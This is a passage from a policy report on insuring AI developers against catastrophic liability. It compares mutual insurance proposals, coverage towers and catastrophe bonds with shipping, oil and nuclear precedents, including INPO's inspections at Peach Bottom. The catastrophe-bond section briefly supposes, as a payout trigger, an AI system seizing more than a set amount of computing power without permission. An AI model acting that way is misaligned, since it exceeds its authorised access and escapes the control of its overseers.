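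Trout keeps the mandate narrow because he thinks a broad one would achieve little. If the law made thousands of businesses buy $100 million of general AI cover, insurers would compete to sell it, but they would treat catastrophes as a small part of a large portfolio and nobody would build a specialist institution. With a $2 billion requirement, the problem would be too little supply. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few specialist companies might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, but that supply would probably fail much beyond $500 million. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, if it were available at all.

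The mandate would therefore create a demand for insurance that the ordinary market could not meet. Developers could meet it by forming a mutual, under the threat of a more expensive joint underwriting association if they didn't. But the threat only works if one of the two exists before the mandate takes effect. Otherwise developers would have to stop work because they couldn't get insurance, which Trout himself calls a pyrrhic victory. His rating rule also makes it harder to found a mutual, because a new insurer with five customers and no record would need a lot of capital to get an A rating.

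In his 2024 paper, Trout paired compulsory insurance with strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove negligence. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not other companies in the supply chain, and it would be capped. A cap makes the risk much easier to insure, but victims aren't compensated for losses above it unless someone else pays. Scholars also disagree about punitive damages. Trout and colleagues cite the law professor Gabriel Weil, who wants to expand them so that a developer pays for the catastrophe it nearly caused, while others would limit or bar them to make the risk easier to insure.

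*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that a bankrupt developer's rivals cover the damages it cannot pay. Friedman models the plan on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay claims against an insurer that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, but these inputs measure a developer's size more than its care, so a company that improved its safeguards without shrinking would owe the same share as before.

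Friedman's default rule is that rivals pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. But he doubts that bankruptcy is always wise, since the company might be close to a safety breakthrough, or a less scrupulous buyer might acquire its staff and technology. Rivals could instead start paying once the responsible company has paid a fixed sum, perhaps through a loan that it later repays. Friedman expects that developers facing such bills might then set up a mutual to protect themselves, with more cover for members that adopt more safeguards. He acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts finding developers liable.

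*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three tiers: mandatory private liability insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for rare disasters. This nearly reverses the arrangement in Trout's mutual, because rival developers would share the cost of one another's ordinary failures while taxpayers would pay for the catastrophes that the developers have the most reason to monitor.

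*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes compulsory pools for finance, healthcare and human resources, modelled on the mutuals that insure ships. Members would include both AI vendors and the organisations that use their systems. An employer, for example, would have to join if it used AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover the money from any negligent member. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the cost between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would pay the rest.

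| Proposal | Who takes part | Is it compulsory? | How much it covers | Who pays beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary mutual | Frontier developers that choose to join | No | Whatever the members agree | The responsible developer, then taxpayers or victims |
| Trout's narrow mandate | A few frontier developers | Insurance is, but joining a mutual is not | About $2 billion or more per developer | The responsible developer, then taxpayers or victims |
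| Friedman's residual liability | All frontier developers | Yes | As much as the whole industry can pay | Taxpayers or victims |
| *Reinsuring AI* | Frontier developers and an industry pool | Insurance is | Ordinary losses | The federal government, as reinsurer |
| Afroze's sector pools | Vendors and users of AI in each sector | Yes, above a certain size | $500 million from the pools | Reinsurers |

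Afroze's pools would have far more members than a club of frontier developers, but their members might still suffer losses at the same time. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A fault in one of those models could lead banks, hospitals and employers to file claims in the same week, when each pool would be relying on the others for help.

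### The layers of a coverage tower

Money to cover a catastrophe would come in layers, each starting where the one below it ends, an arrangement insurers call a "coverage tower." The responsible developer would first pay a deductible. The mutual would then use its capital, the money that members have already paid in. If that ran out, it would issue a call, which requires members to pay more. Above the calls, reinsurers or investors in catastrophe bonds would pay up to an agreed limit. The responsible developer would pay any further damages until it had nothing left, and the rest would fall on the government or on victims who go uncompensated.

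The mutual could also have its reinsurance pay out before it calls on members for more money. It would then make fewer calls, but the reinsurance would cost more because it would cover smaller and more frequent losses. The shipping mutuals have most of their reinsurance pay out before their largest calls.

### How shipowners share large claims

Shipowners began to form mutuals in 1855. According to Afroze, the British Merchant Shipping Act of 1854 had exposed them to new liabilities, such as injuries to crew and passengers, that marine insurers did not want to cover. These mutuals became the protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which insure shipowners against liability for harm to other people. Twelve of them now belong to the International Group of P&I Clubs and cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs are a closer match for AI than property insurance is, because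 they mainly cover liability.

The UK P&I Club (2025) published the group's arrangements for the policy year 2026/27, which divide one large claim as follows.

| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All twelve clubs, through a pool |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mostly outside reinsurers, in three layers |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers that sell a separate "overspill" policy |
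| Above $3.35 billion | The clubs, which can call on their shipowners |

Afroze puts the ultimate backstop from those last calls at about $9 billion, using the previous year's arrangements.

The clubs also own a reinsurer called Hydra. According to the International Group of P&I Clubs, in 2024/25 Hydra reinsured the part of the pool above $30 million and kept a separate account for each club, so that one club's money could not be used to pay another's losses. In 2026/27 it also bears up to $103.6 million of the year's losses in the first reinsurance layer.

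Suppose a ship causes $1 billion of damage. Its club pays $10 million, the pool pays $90 million and Hydra pays up to $103.6 million. Outside reinsurers pay the remaining $800 million or so. Shipowners therefore share roughly the first fifth of the loss and buy the rest of their protection from reinsurers, which have long experience of shipwrecks and oil spills. Trout and colleagues don't expect an AI mutual to be able to do the same.

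Shipowners pay for accidents at other clubs. West P&I, one of the twelve clubs in the group, reported lower claims of its own than it expected one year, but its share of the pool's claims helped push its total costs to 103.9% of its premiums. Only one of the 17 claims that members had notified to the pool came from West. The group also adjusts what it charges by type of ship. For 2026/27 it raised the reinsurance rate for container ships by 15% and lowered the rate for tankers carrying persistent oil by 8%. The owner of a container ship of 150,000 gross tons will pay about $154,000 towards the group's reinsurance.

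The most discouraging detail for AI is that the reinsurers limit their total yearly cover for malicious cyberattacks and pandemics, either of which can affect many ships at once. For most accidents, they will pay up to $2.35 billion per claim, however many claims there are in a year. For these two risks, they will pay no more than $1.6 billion a year each towards the parts of claims above $750 million. If claims exceed those caps, the clubs have agreed to share the shortfall, so shipowners keep their full cover but carry more of the risk themselves. AI catastrophes might well involve a cyberattack or a pandemic, and AI developers have no 170-year claims record like the clubs' to reassure a reinsurer.

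### How oil companies divide a loss

Oil Insurance Limited (OIL) more closely resembles a club of AI developers because its members are a small number of very large companies. Sixteen oil companies founded it in 1972. Bermuda:Re+ILS (2019) reported that it had more than fifty members with over $3 trillion of insured assets and covered each for up to $400 million. But OIL mainly insures its members' own property. It covers liability for pollution but excludes most other harm to outsiders.

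OIL hardly tries to predict losses. It pays a claim and then collects the money from its members over the next five years, at 20% a year. Marsh's *A Guide to Oil Insurance Limited (OIL)* (2013) explains how OIL divides the losses. OIL takes the value of assets from each member's audited accounts, raises it for risky work such as offshore drilling, and lowers it for members that accept larger deductibles. A member's share of this weighted total is its share of that year's losses, and it stays fixed even if the company later shrinks.

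When a member had a $300 million loss, the most that OIL would pay at the time, all members together funded 60% of it, or $180 million. Another member with 4% of the weighted assets therefore owed $7.2 million, or $1.44 million a year for five years. For the other $120 million, the company that had the loss could join a second pool that shared such costs, go without that part of the cover, or accept a retrospective premium and repay the money itself at $24 million a year. The last option combined self-insurance with a five-year loan. Since 2019, only members with an investment-grade credit rating have been able to use it, because OIL could lose money if a borrower failed.

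The same method could suit AI developers, whose riskiness an insurer can't yet calculate. It lets a mutual start without accurate prices and still sets each member's debt by a rule that everyone accepted beforehand. The book value of a developer's buildings and chips would be a poor measure of its size, because it has little to do with how much harm the developer's models could do. Computing power, revenue or the number of users might work better, though each would favour some members over others.

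### Catastrophe bonds and government guarantees

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before a disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes one for AI. Investors would put cash into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and developers would pay the investors a yearly fee. If a specified catastrophe occurred, the cash would go towards damages; otherwise, investors would get it back when the bond matured. Each developer's fee would depend on an independent index of its safety practices.

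AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want four to six times that amount on top, because nobody knows the real odds. The annual fee would then be 10% to 14% of the cover. If five developers each paid $10 million, their $50 million would buy roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Both the 2% and the $10 million are guesses, so these figures illustrate what a given budget would buy and are not a forecast of the terms investors would accept.

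The hardest part of designing the bond is defining what triggers a payout. A court judgment would be accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of computing power without permission, would release the money quickly but might not match the harm. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) calls this mismatch a serious drawback and notes that no suitable measure exists for AI. Investors would also tend to lose money on the bond just as a disaster pushed down their technology shares.

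Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds could replace an insurer, because someone would still have to assess the developers before investors could judge the price. They also note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

A government can promise far more than investors can. Pool Re (2026), the British terrorism reinsurer, has an unlimited Treasury guarantee for losses that exceed its other resources. Its member insurers pay the first losses. Above them, Pool Re has a £7.4 billion fund, £2.75 billion of commercial reinsurance and £0.1 billion from investors through a type of catastrophe bond. It pays the Treasury a yearly premium for the guarantee but has never had to use it. American nuclear law also has a government layer, above those funded by private insurers and the industry.

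Trout and colleagues argue that governments already guarantee AI developers in practice, since no government could credibly refuse to help after a disaster. An explicit guarantee would let the government charge for that help and demand security measures or disclosure in return. The government could also give the insurer summary results from classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce. But a cheap guarantee could make developers less careful, as the American terrorism insurance programme appears to have made insurers.

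### Five developers and three catastrophes

To see how far the money would go, suppose five developers of equal size form a mutual, and each has a $2 billion policy above a $500 million deductible. The $2 billion is the minimum in Trout's mandate, and the $500 million of outside cover is the top of AI Frontiers' starting range. The other numbers are invented.

The assumptions are:

- One developer causes all the damage in a single event, and a court holds it liable for the full amount.
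- The mutual has $500 million of capital, $100 million from each member.
- It can call on each member for another $200 million, or $1 billion in total, and all five pay.
- Reinsurers and bond investors supply $500 million above the calls.
- After the disaster, each developer could raise $50 billion in total before going bankrupt, including its deductible and its call.
- There is no government guarantee, and legal costs and delays are ignored.

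| Source of money | $1 billion loss | $10 billion loss | $500 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible developer's deductible | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Mutual's capital | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Calls on all five members | None | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Reinsurers and bond investors | None | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Responsible developer's other money | None | $7.5 billion | $49.3 billion |
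| Government or uncompensated victims | None | None | $448.2 billion |

The mutual can pay the $1 billion loss without calling on its members for more money, but doing so uses up its capital. The members would then have to put in another $100 million each before it could safely insure them again.

In the $10 billion case, the insurance runs out at $2.5 billion, and victims receive the rest only because the responsible developer is rich enough to pay it. Each of its four rivals loses $300 million, including its share of the capital. A smaller developer that caused the same accident and could raise only $3 billion in total would have $2.3 billion left after paying its deductible and its call, so victims would receive $4.8 billion of the $10 billion.

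In the $500 billion case, the mutual's policy makes almost no difference. The responsible developer goes bankrupt, and victims receive $51.8 billion, or about 10% of what the court awarded them. Friedman's residual liability would help much more, because the other four developers would owe the missing $448.2 billion, or about $112 billion each. They could not pay that much, but if each had $49.8 billion left after its call, together they would add $199.2 billion, and victims would receive $251 billion in total. This would bankrupt every frontier developer in the mutual and still leave almost half of the award unpaid. Even this is optimistic, because investors would probably not lend $50 billion to an AI company just after another one had caused such a disaster.

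A government guarantee could fill the gap, but its cost to taxpayers would depend heavily on where it began. If it began at $2.5 billion, where the insurance ends, taxpayers in the middle case would pay $7.5 billion that the developer could have paid itself. If it began only after the responsible developer had run out of money, taxpayers would pay nothing in the middle case and $448.2 billion in the largest one. The later starting point would give victims the same protection without rescuing the developer's shareholders.

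Losses from some disasters would exceed these sums. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. The $251 billion that could bankrupt all five developers would cover about 2.5% of those losses.

No payout can compensate for an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. There might be nobody left to claim the money, no court to award it and no company to pay it. An insurance mutual could be useful against such a catastrophe only by helping to prevent it.

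### Few members and shared flaws

In the example, only one developer has an accident. A mutual with five members has little protection if several have one at once. Suppose three developers have built the same flawed safeguard into their models, and criminals exploit it to cause $2.5 billion of damage through each. After deductibles, the three have claims of $2 billion each, or $6 billion together. The mutual still has only $2 billion, so it can pay a third of each claim. Of its $1 billion in calls, $600 million would have to come from the three companies being sued.

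OIL deals with this by limiting what it will pay for one event, however many members it affects. Claims Journal (2014) reported that from 2015 the limit would be $1.2 billion, three times the limit for a single member. If an earthquake cost ten members $400 million each, they would share the $1.2 billion and receive 30 cents for every dollar lost. The limit protects the insurer from ruin by leaving its members to bear the rest of their losses. If a member of an AI mutual could not cover the rest, victims would bear the shortfall.

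Hurricanes in 2005 cost OIL $2.8 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007), and it cut its limit for one event from $1 billion to $500 million before raising it to $750 million. By 2013 it had separated Atlantic storm risk from its other risks. All members shared the first $300 million of Atlantic storm losses each year, and only those with property in the path of the storms shared the remainder. OIL had also agreed in advance to apply the same restrictions to any other region that had a single windstorm loss of $750 million, or $1 billion in windstorm losses over five years.

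An AI mutual could likewise keep a separate pool for some members, such as developers that release their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work), which lets anyone run the models. But OIL could see from a map which members were exposed to hurricanes, whereas an AI insurer might not discover that two models share a weakness until someone exploits it.

Adding members would help only if their risks were different. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* considers member-owned insurers plausible for sectors whose companies have similar AI risks, since the insurers can pay smaller losses themselves and buy reinsurance for large ones. That similarity makes it easier to write common rules and divide costs but also makes simultaneous losses more likely, a problem that would be extreme for frontier developers.

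### Large and small members

Real developers vary in size. Suppose the five members' shares of the mutual are 50%, 25%, 15%, 5% and 5%. A $1 billion call would cost the largest member $500 million and each of the two smallest $50 million. If the largest member caused the accident, half of the call would have to come from a company already in trouble, and its rivals would contribute only the other $500 million.

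OIL requires security in advance from any member whose share of a pool is more than 30%, and from companies with weak credit ratings. This is usually a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the member doesn't. An AI mutual could adopt both rules, but a young developer that spends more than it earns might find a letter of credit expensive. Trout suggests that the cover a small developer has to buy could grow with its activity. This would make joining cheaper, but it would leave less money for victims if a small company did unexpectedly large harm.

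Unequal size also makes it hard to allocate votes. OIL gives members more votes as they pay more premium and stay longer. If an AI mutual did the same, its largest member might control half the votes, which would undermine Trout's argument that a mutual is independent of any single policyholder. With one vote per company, the three smallest members in this example could outvote the other two while paying only 25% of the costs. They could then set tough rules for the leaders or make the leaders pay for generous cover. Requiring a majority of both members and premiums would prevent both, but would also make it easier to block a costly new safeguard.

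### Members that leave after a loss

A member that expects to pay for a rival's accident over five years has a reason to leave in the first year. OIL removes most of the gain from leaving by charging a departing member its full unpaid share of past losses, roughly what it would have paid over the next five years. Auditors typically make members record this sum in their accounts even if they don't plan to leave. The shipping clubs have a similar charge, called a release call, which West P&I set at 15% for 2026/27.

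If an AI mutual spread the $200 million call in the example over five years, each member would pay $40 million a year. A member that left after the first payment would owe the other $160 million at once. The mutual would need a contract that courts in the member's home country would enforce, and perhaps a deposit as well.

An exit charge secures money for past losses but does not stop members from leaving. Nine of OIL's shareholders, with about 12% of its weighted assets, left at the start of 2007, according to Insurance Post's *OIL to lose 9 members at 1/1*. World Insurance Report's *The Oil Group of Companies* counted twelve that had announced they would leave, nine of them regulated utilities. Oil producers had earned more after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita because energy prices rose, but most utilities had not and had little ability to absorb the cost of their losses.

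OIL survived their departure because it had dozens of other members. If one of five AI developers left, each remaining member's share of the next loss would rise by a quarter, and another might leave as a result. A mandate would make this less likely, because a company that left would still need a qualifying policy elsewhere.

### Why would a rich developer join?

The richest developers have the least need for the mutual's money. In the earlier example of five equal members, a developer that joined at a flat rate would trade a 1% yearly chance of losing $2 billion for roughly a 5% yearly chance of losing $400 million, at the same average cost. A start-up might welcome that trade, but a company with $100 billion in cash could absorb either loss. If its rivals were more careless, it would also pay more into the mutual than it could expect to get back.

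A developer might still join a mutual to gain some influence over careless rivals, share the cost of safety research or help prevent stricter laws. But none of these benefits requires much insurance, and the developer could get several of them from an industry standards body without promising to pay for anyone else's disaster.

A voluntary mutual would therefore appeal least to the companies whose money it most needs. Each compulsory scheme changes this differently. Under Trout's mandate, a rich developer could not use a pure captive and would have to choose between a mutual that it partly controls and a more expensive policy from a joint underwriting association. Under Friedman's residual liability, it would owe money for its rivals' catastrophes whether or not it joined a mutual. The richer it was, the more of the bill it could have to pay if weaker rivals went bankrupt. Joining a mutual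 would at least let it inspect those rivals before a catastrophe.

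## What did mutual insurance and peer inspection achieve in nuclear power?

American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since 1980, and the country has had no reactor accident as serious as Three Mile Island since then. Four separate organisations run the nuclear arrangements and only one of them is a mutual insurer, though proposals for an AI mutual tend to treat the arrangements as a single system.

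Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, while American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is a joint underwriting association. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a non-profit that inspects plants. The plant operators set it up and fund it, and it sells no insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses the plants.

| Organisation | Who runs it | Main job | What it can do about a careless operator |
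|---|---|---|---|
| NEIL | The operators it insures | Pays for members' own losses | Charge more, set conditions or refuse cover |
| ANI | Insurance companies | Pays for harm to the public | Charge more, set conditions or refuse cover |
| INPO | A board of nuclear chief executives | Inspects and grades plants, and trains staff | Embarrass its managers in front of their peers |
| NRC | Federal commissioners | Licenses and inspects plants | Fine the operator or shut the plant |

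### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a safety valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, went against his training, worked out what was happening and prevented damage to the reactor. Eighteen months later, essentially the same failure occurred at Three Mile Island. The operators there didn't realise that they only needed to isolate the valve, and part of the reactor's core melted.

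Jack Devanney, who tells this story on his Substack, writes that nobody had passed the lesson of Davis-Besse on to the rest of the industry. He is a fierce critic of the NRC and wants a different system of inspection, which may colour his account. But James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, said something similar in 2010 when he testified to the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, he listed the sharing of operating experience among the weaknesses that Three Mile Island had exposed, along with training and emergency response.

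A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and the operators founded INPO in December 1979. Their motive was largely self-preservation. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, telling other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Electricity can come from other sources, so after one more accident the public could decide to do without nuclear power altogether.

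### Who paid for the accident

The Three Mile Island accident cost the plant's owner far more than it cost the liability insurers. The insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's July 2025 fact sheet *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

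The owner, a group of companies called GPU, had $300 million of property insurance from a pool of commercial insurers, and the damage looked likely to use up all of it. That limit applied to the whole site for the year and the pool could not restore it, so the undamaged reactor next door would also have had no cover. If that reactor was uninsured, banks were unlikely to lend GPU the hundreds of millions of dollars it needed to avoid insolvency.

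Nuclear Mutual Limited, the older mutual, then accepted GPU as a member and insured the undamaged reactor in time for the loans to go through. The mutual's lawyers, Baker & McKenzie (1982), gave this account while trying to persuade the NRC not to make operators buy cover from both the mutual and the pool, so they had reason to praise their client. Still, the mutual's members all needed the industry to survive, which gave it a reason to help that an ordinary insurer lacked.

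The letter also establishes that about 14 operators formed the first nuclear mutual, Nuclear Mutual Limited, in 1972. It began business on 1 January 1973, six years before the accident, and had a committee of members' engineers who advised on premiums and loss-prevention standards. So when the lesson from Davis-Besse failed to spread, the industry already had a mutual with a financial interest in its members' safety and engineers to advise it.

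Baker & McKenzie credit the mutual with making more insurance available. From 1957 to 1971, the commercial pool had no competitor and raised its property limit from $63.9 million to $84 million. It went up to $100 million when the mutual entered the market with a policy of that size, and by 1982 the mutual offered $500 million and the pool $460 million. The lawyers concede that inflation and Three Mile Island also pushed limits up. The episode still counts against Trout's preference for a single specialised insurer, because a monopoly would have had less reason to keep raising its limits.

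Many operators didn't want to join the mutual, even three years after Three Mile Island had given them strong reason to worry about other operators' plants. In 1982 the mutual insured 29 sites and the pool insured 34. According to Baker & McKenzie, companies that stayed with the pool preferred a fixed premium to the risk of paying for somebody else's accident. If AI developers felt the same way, a voluntary mutual might attract only some of them even after a disaster.

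### NEIL's money

Operators founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) in 1980 in response to the Three Mile Island accident. By 1982 it sold $365 million of property cover for losses above the first $500 million, and in 1997 it merged with Nuclear Mutual Limited. It now insures almost all American nuclear plants against damage. The government helped create demand for this insurance, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of cover at each site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a reactor after an accident. NEIL is the only company that sells this cover to American operators.

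In June 2026 AM Best affirmed NEIL's financial strength rating at A (Excellent) and raised its outlook from stable to positive. NEIL aims to hold enough money to pay for two losses at the full policy limit. If that weren't enough, it could stop paying distributions to members and call on each member for up to ten times that member's annual premium. NEIL has never made such a call, but members must have an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral so that they could pay.

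AM Best calls NEIL's operating performance "marginal", although NEIL makes an underwriting profit in most years, before counting the money it returns to members. Occasional very large losses make its results uneven.

It took the nuclear mutuals decades to become this strong. In July 1982 Nuclear Mutual Limited had $146.6 million of accumulated surplus, which would have covered less than a third of a single $500 million loss. It depended on reinsurance, current premiums and its right to bill members for the rest. A new AI mutual would be in a similar position, and its members would have to be prepared to pay when billed.

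### The cover for harm to the public

The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has extended to 2065, governs liability for nuclear accidents. The NRC lists the current layers of coverage as follows.

| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | ANI, under the policy for the site |
| Next $15 billion or so | The owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor |
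| A further $750 million or so | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million more per reactor |
| Anything above that | Nobody automatically, but Congress must consider further relief |

Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of harm to the public. ANI pays the first $500 million, and the reactor owners split the other $4.5 billion, paying about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors owes about $474 million, even if the accident happened at another company's plant. For a $20 billion accident, ANI and the reactor owners would together pay about $16.3 billion, and victims would have to ask Congress for the remaining $3.7 billion.

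The second layer works much like a mutual's call on its members, but the law requires operators to take part. They owe the same amount per reactor, however careful they are. This gives them a reason to monitor one another but no direct reward for being safer than the rest.

American Nuclear Insurers' chronology lists the creation of this shared layer before the Three Mile Island accident. Operators were therefore already liable for one another's disasters when the accident happened, but they had no joint inspectorate. Devanney writes that they were slow to realise what the law meant for them. They responded to this liability only after a disaster, but proposals for AI, including Friedman's residual liability, rely on companies responding before one.

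Price-Anderson also caps the responsible operator's liability at the total of the insurance layers, which weakens the operator's incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

Liability cover for nuclear plants is now cheap. ANI's average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit. The insurers whom Trout consulted would charge 6% to 10% of the limit for catastrophic AI risk, which is 27 to 45 times as much per dollar of cover. Only reactors of more than 100 megawatts need the full $500 million of cover, according to the American Nuclear Society, a professional body. That is a precedent for requiring less cover from small AI developers, though a reactor's power is a better guide to the harm it could do than a developer's revenue would be.

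American Nuclear Insurers reinsures part of NEIL's business, so some of the same insurers could lose money on both damage to the plant and the public's claims.

### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

INPO's main tool is the peer evaluation, an inspection that brings in staff from other nuclear companies. In 2010 a team had about 20 people. A third were INPO's own inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from different companies for that one visit. Nobody in this last group could work for the company under inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up its findings and discussing them with INPO's president. INPO visited each site about every two years.

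The evaluators look at the condition of equipment, what staff know, whether the procedures are sound and how well managers run the plant. INPO then presents the results to the company's chief executive in front of the management team. It also studies significant events across the industry and circulates the lessons, which nobody did after Davis-Besse. The visiting evaluators also spread ideas by taking home whatever the plant does well.

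INPO gives each plant an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5. One chief executive used the phrase "management by embarrassment" for the annual meeting at which INPO's president showed these grades to the heads of all the companies. Taylor and Wolak quote the executive's account from Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO's early years. In that account, the companies with a 1 appeared first and received lots of praise. By the time the president reached the 4s and 5s, their chief executives were uneasy, and a frank discussion of their problems followed.

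Few commercial penalties work this way. A chief executive might regard a higher premium as a small cost to pass on to customers, but had to sit in that room in person. Only people inside the industry received the grades, and the detailed reports were confidential.

Insurance gives utilities another reason to take INPO's judgments seriously. In 1984 NEIL required Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of cover, to direct INPO to send NEIL each evaluation report on its plants. World Nuclear News reports that a plant's grade also affects what it pays for cover from the industry's mutual, but doesn't say by how much. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, which would make the formally voluntary membership compulsory in practice.

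In addition to relying on INPO, NEIL has its own loss-prevention department, whose staff and contractors include nuclear engineers, according to AM Best. Devanney also repeats a single anecdote from the manager of a university research reactor outside INPO, who said he worried far more about his insurer's inspectors than about the NRC's. The manager said he used to plant a harmless error in his paperwork so that the NRC's inspector would have something to find.

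### What happened at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known example of INPO's peer pressure. In Taylor and Wolak's account, which draws on Rees, INPO found managers unwilling to enforce standards and found serious problems again a year later. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a stern letter to the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, and met him privately. When this failed, INPO formed a panel of executives from other companies. The panel harshly criticized senior management, and Philadelphia Electric's board eventually pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

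The government plays a much larger part in Pate's own chronology. He sent it to a committee of the company's board in January 1988, and Austin (1988) forwarded it to the NRC on the company's behalf. After an evaluation in December 1984, INPO warned the chief executive about falling standards. It gave the plant a 5 after the next evaluation, in December 1985, and Pate complained that managers had been defensive when they heard the results. In October 1986 INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

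On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on shift. The NRC learned this from engineers the company had hired from General Electric to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first told the company's managers, without success. INPO formed its panel in April, after the shutdown and at the chief executive's request. Taylor and Wolak's summary of the case leaves out the NRC's order, which makes peer pressure look more powerful than it was.

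The company's internal interviews later produced allegations that almost every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months, that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights. INPO's inspectors had correctly identified weak supervision and poor attitudes two years earlier, but they didn't discover how bad the behaviour had become. They had raised the plant's grade only five months before the shutdown.

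Even after the shutdown, INPO depended on the company's cooperation. In December 1987 it asked to see the records of the internal investigation, and the company refused. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and insisted, and the company then let an INPO manager read them at its headquarters. The records made a stack seven inches thick, and the company had written no summary or conclusions.

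In his letter, Pate told the board members that senior management was at fault. The company had disciplined operators and plant managers but nobody at headquarters, and he thought moving the same executives into new positions would change little. A regulator could have made the same criticism, but the board may have found it harder to dismiss when it came from the industry's own inspectorate and from executives who ran similar companies.

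NEIL had an arrangement dating from late 1984 to receive INPO's evaluation reports, so it should have known that the plant was in trouble. Pate's chronology mentions no action by NEIL before the shutdown, though it covers events from INPO's point of view and may omit what the insurer did. Still, it contains no evidence that insurance made a failing member improve.

The NRC wrote in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) that it had lost reasonable assurance that the company would operate the plant safely. It fined the company $1.25 million, a record at the time, and proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The shutdown cost the company far more than the fine. When the NRC let the plant restart in 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance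 to Plant Shut for Napping* put the total at about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement electricity and the company's share of the fine.

Peer pressure probably helped to remove the managers who had let the plant decline, but two years of it had not made them fix the problem. A group of whistleblowers and a regulator with the power to close the plant broke the deadlock. This was an unusually stubborn case. World Nuclear News reports that in INPO's first 15 years, INPO persuaded some other companies to shut plants, or delay starting them, until they had resolved safety problems.

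### What improved after 1979

American nuclear plants performed much better in the decades after the accident.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | Under 50% in the early 1970s, about 63% in the 1980s | About 91% in 2010 |
| Automatic shutdowns of a typical reactor | About seven a year in the 1980s | None in most years by 2010 |
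| Routine radiation exposure of workers | Level in the 1980s | About one-sixth of that level by 2010 |
| INPO's index of plant performance | Level in 1995 | Almost double by 2004 |

The first measure reflects business performance more than safety, since a plant can run for most of the year and still be dangerous. It is relevant to safety mainly because breakdowns and emergency shutdowns keep a plant from running. INPO compiles the index itself, and most of the other figures come from its chief executive's testimony, so the source has an interest in showing that INPO works. INPO also tracks these measures, and managers tend to improve the measures their inspectors track.

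A 1996 study by Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell, summarised by Taylor and Wolak, provides better evidence. It measured how long reactors ran before an unplanned outage. The risk of an outage was already falling at each plant as its staff gained experience, but it fell faster after Three Mile Island. Plants with the worst records before the accident improved most. This would be expected if INPO was helping the weakest plants catch up with the rest, though plants with unusually bad records often improve anyway because those records are partly due to bad luck.

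The absence of another serious accident is harder to interpret. About 100 reactors running for 30 years after 1981 would add roughly 3,000 reactor-years to the record. If accidents had continued at the earlier rate of one per 517 reactor-years, the chance of no accident in that period would have been only about 0.3%, so the clean record would be strong evidence of improvement. But the industry may have been unlucky in 1979. If the true rate had always been one per 1,700 reactor-years, the chance of a clean record would have been about 17% without any improvement.

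### How much credit belongs to insurance

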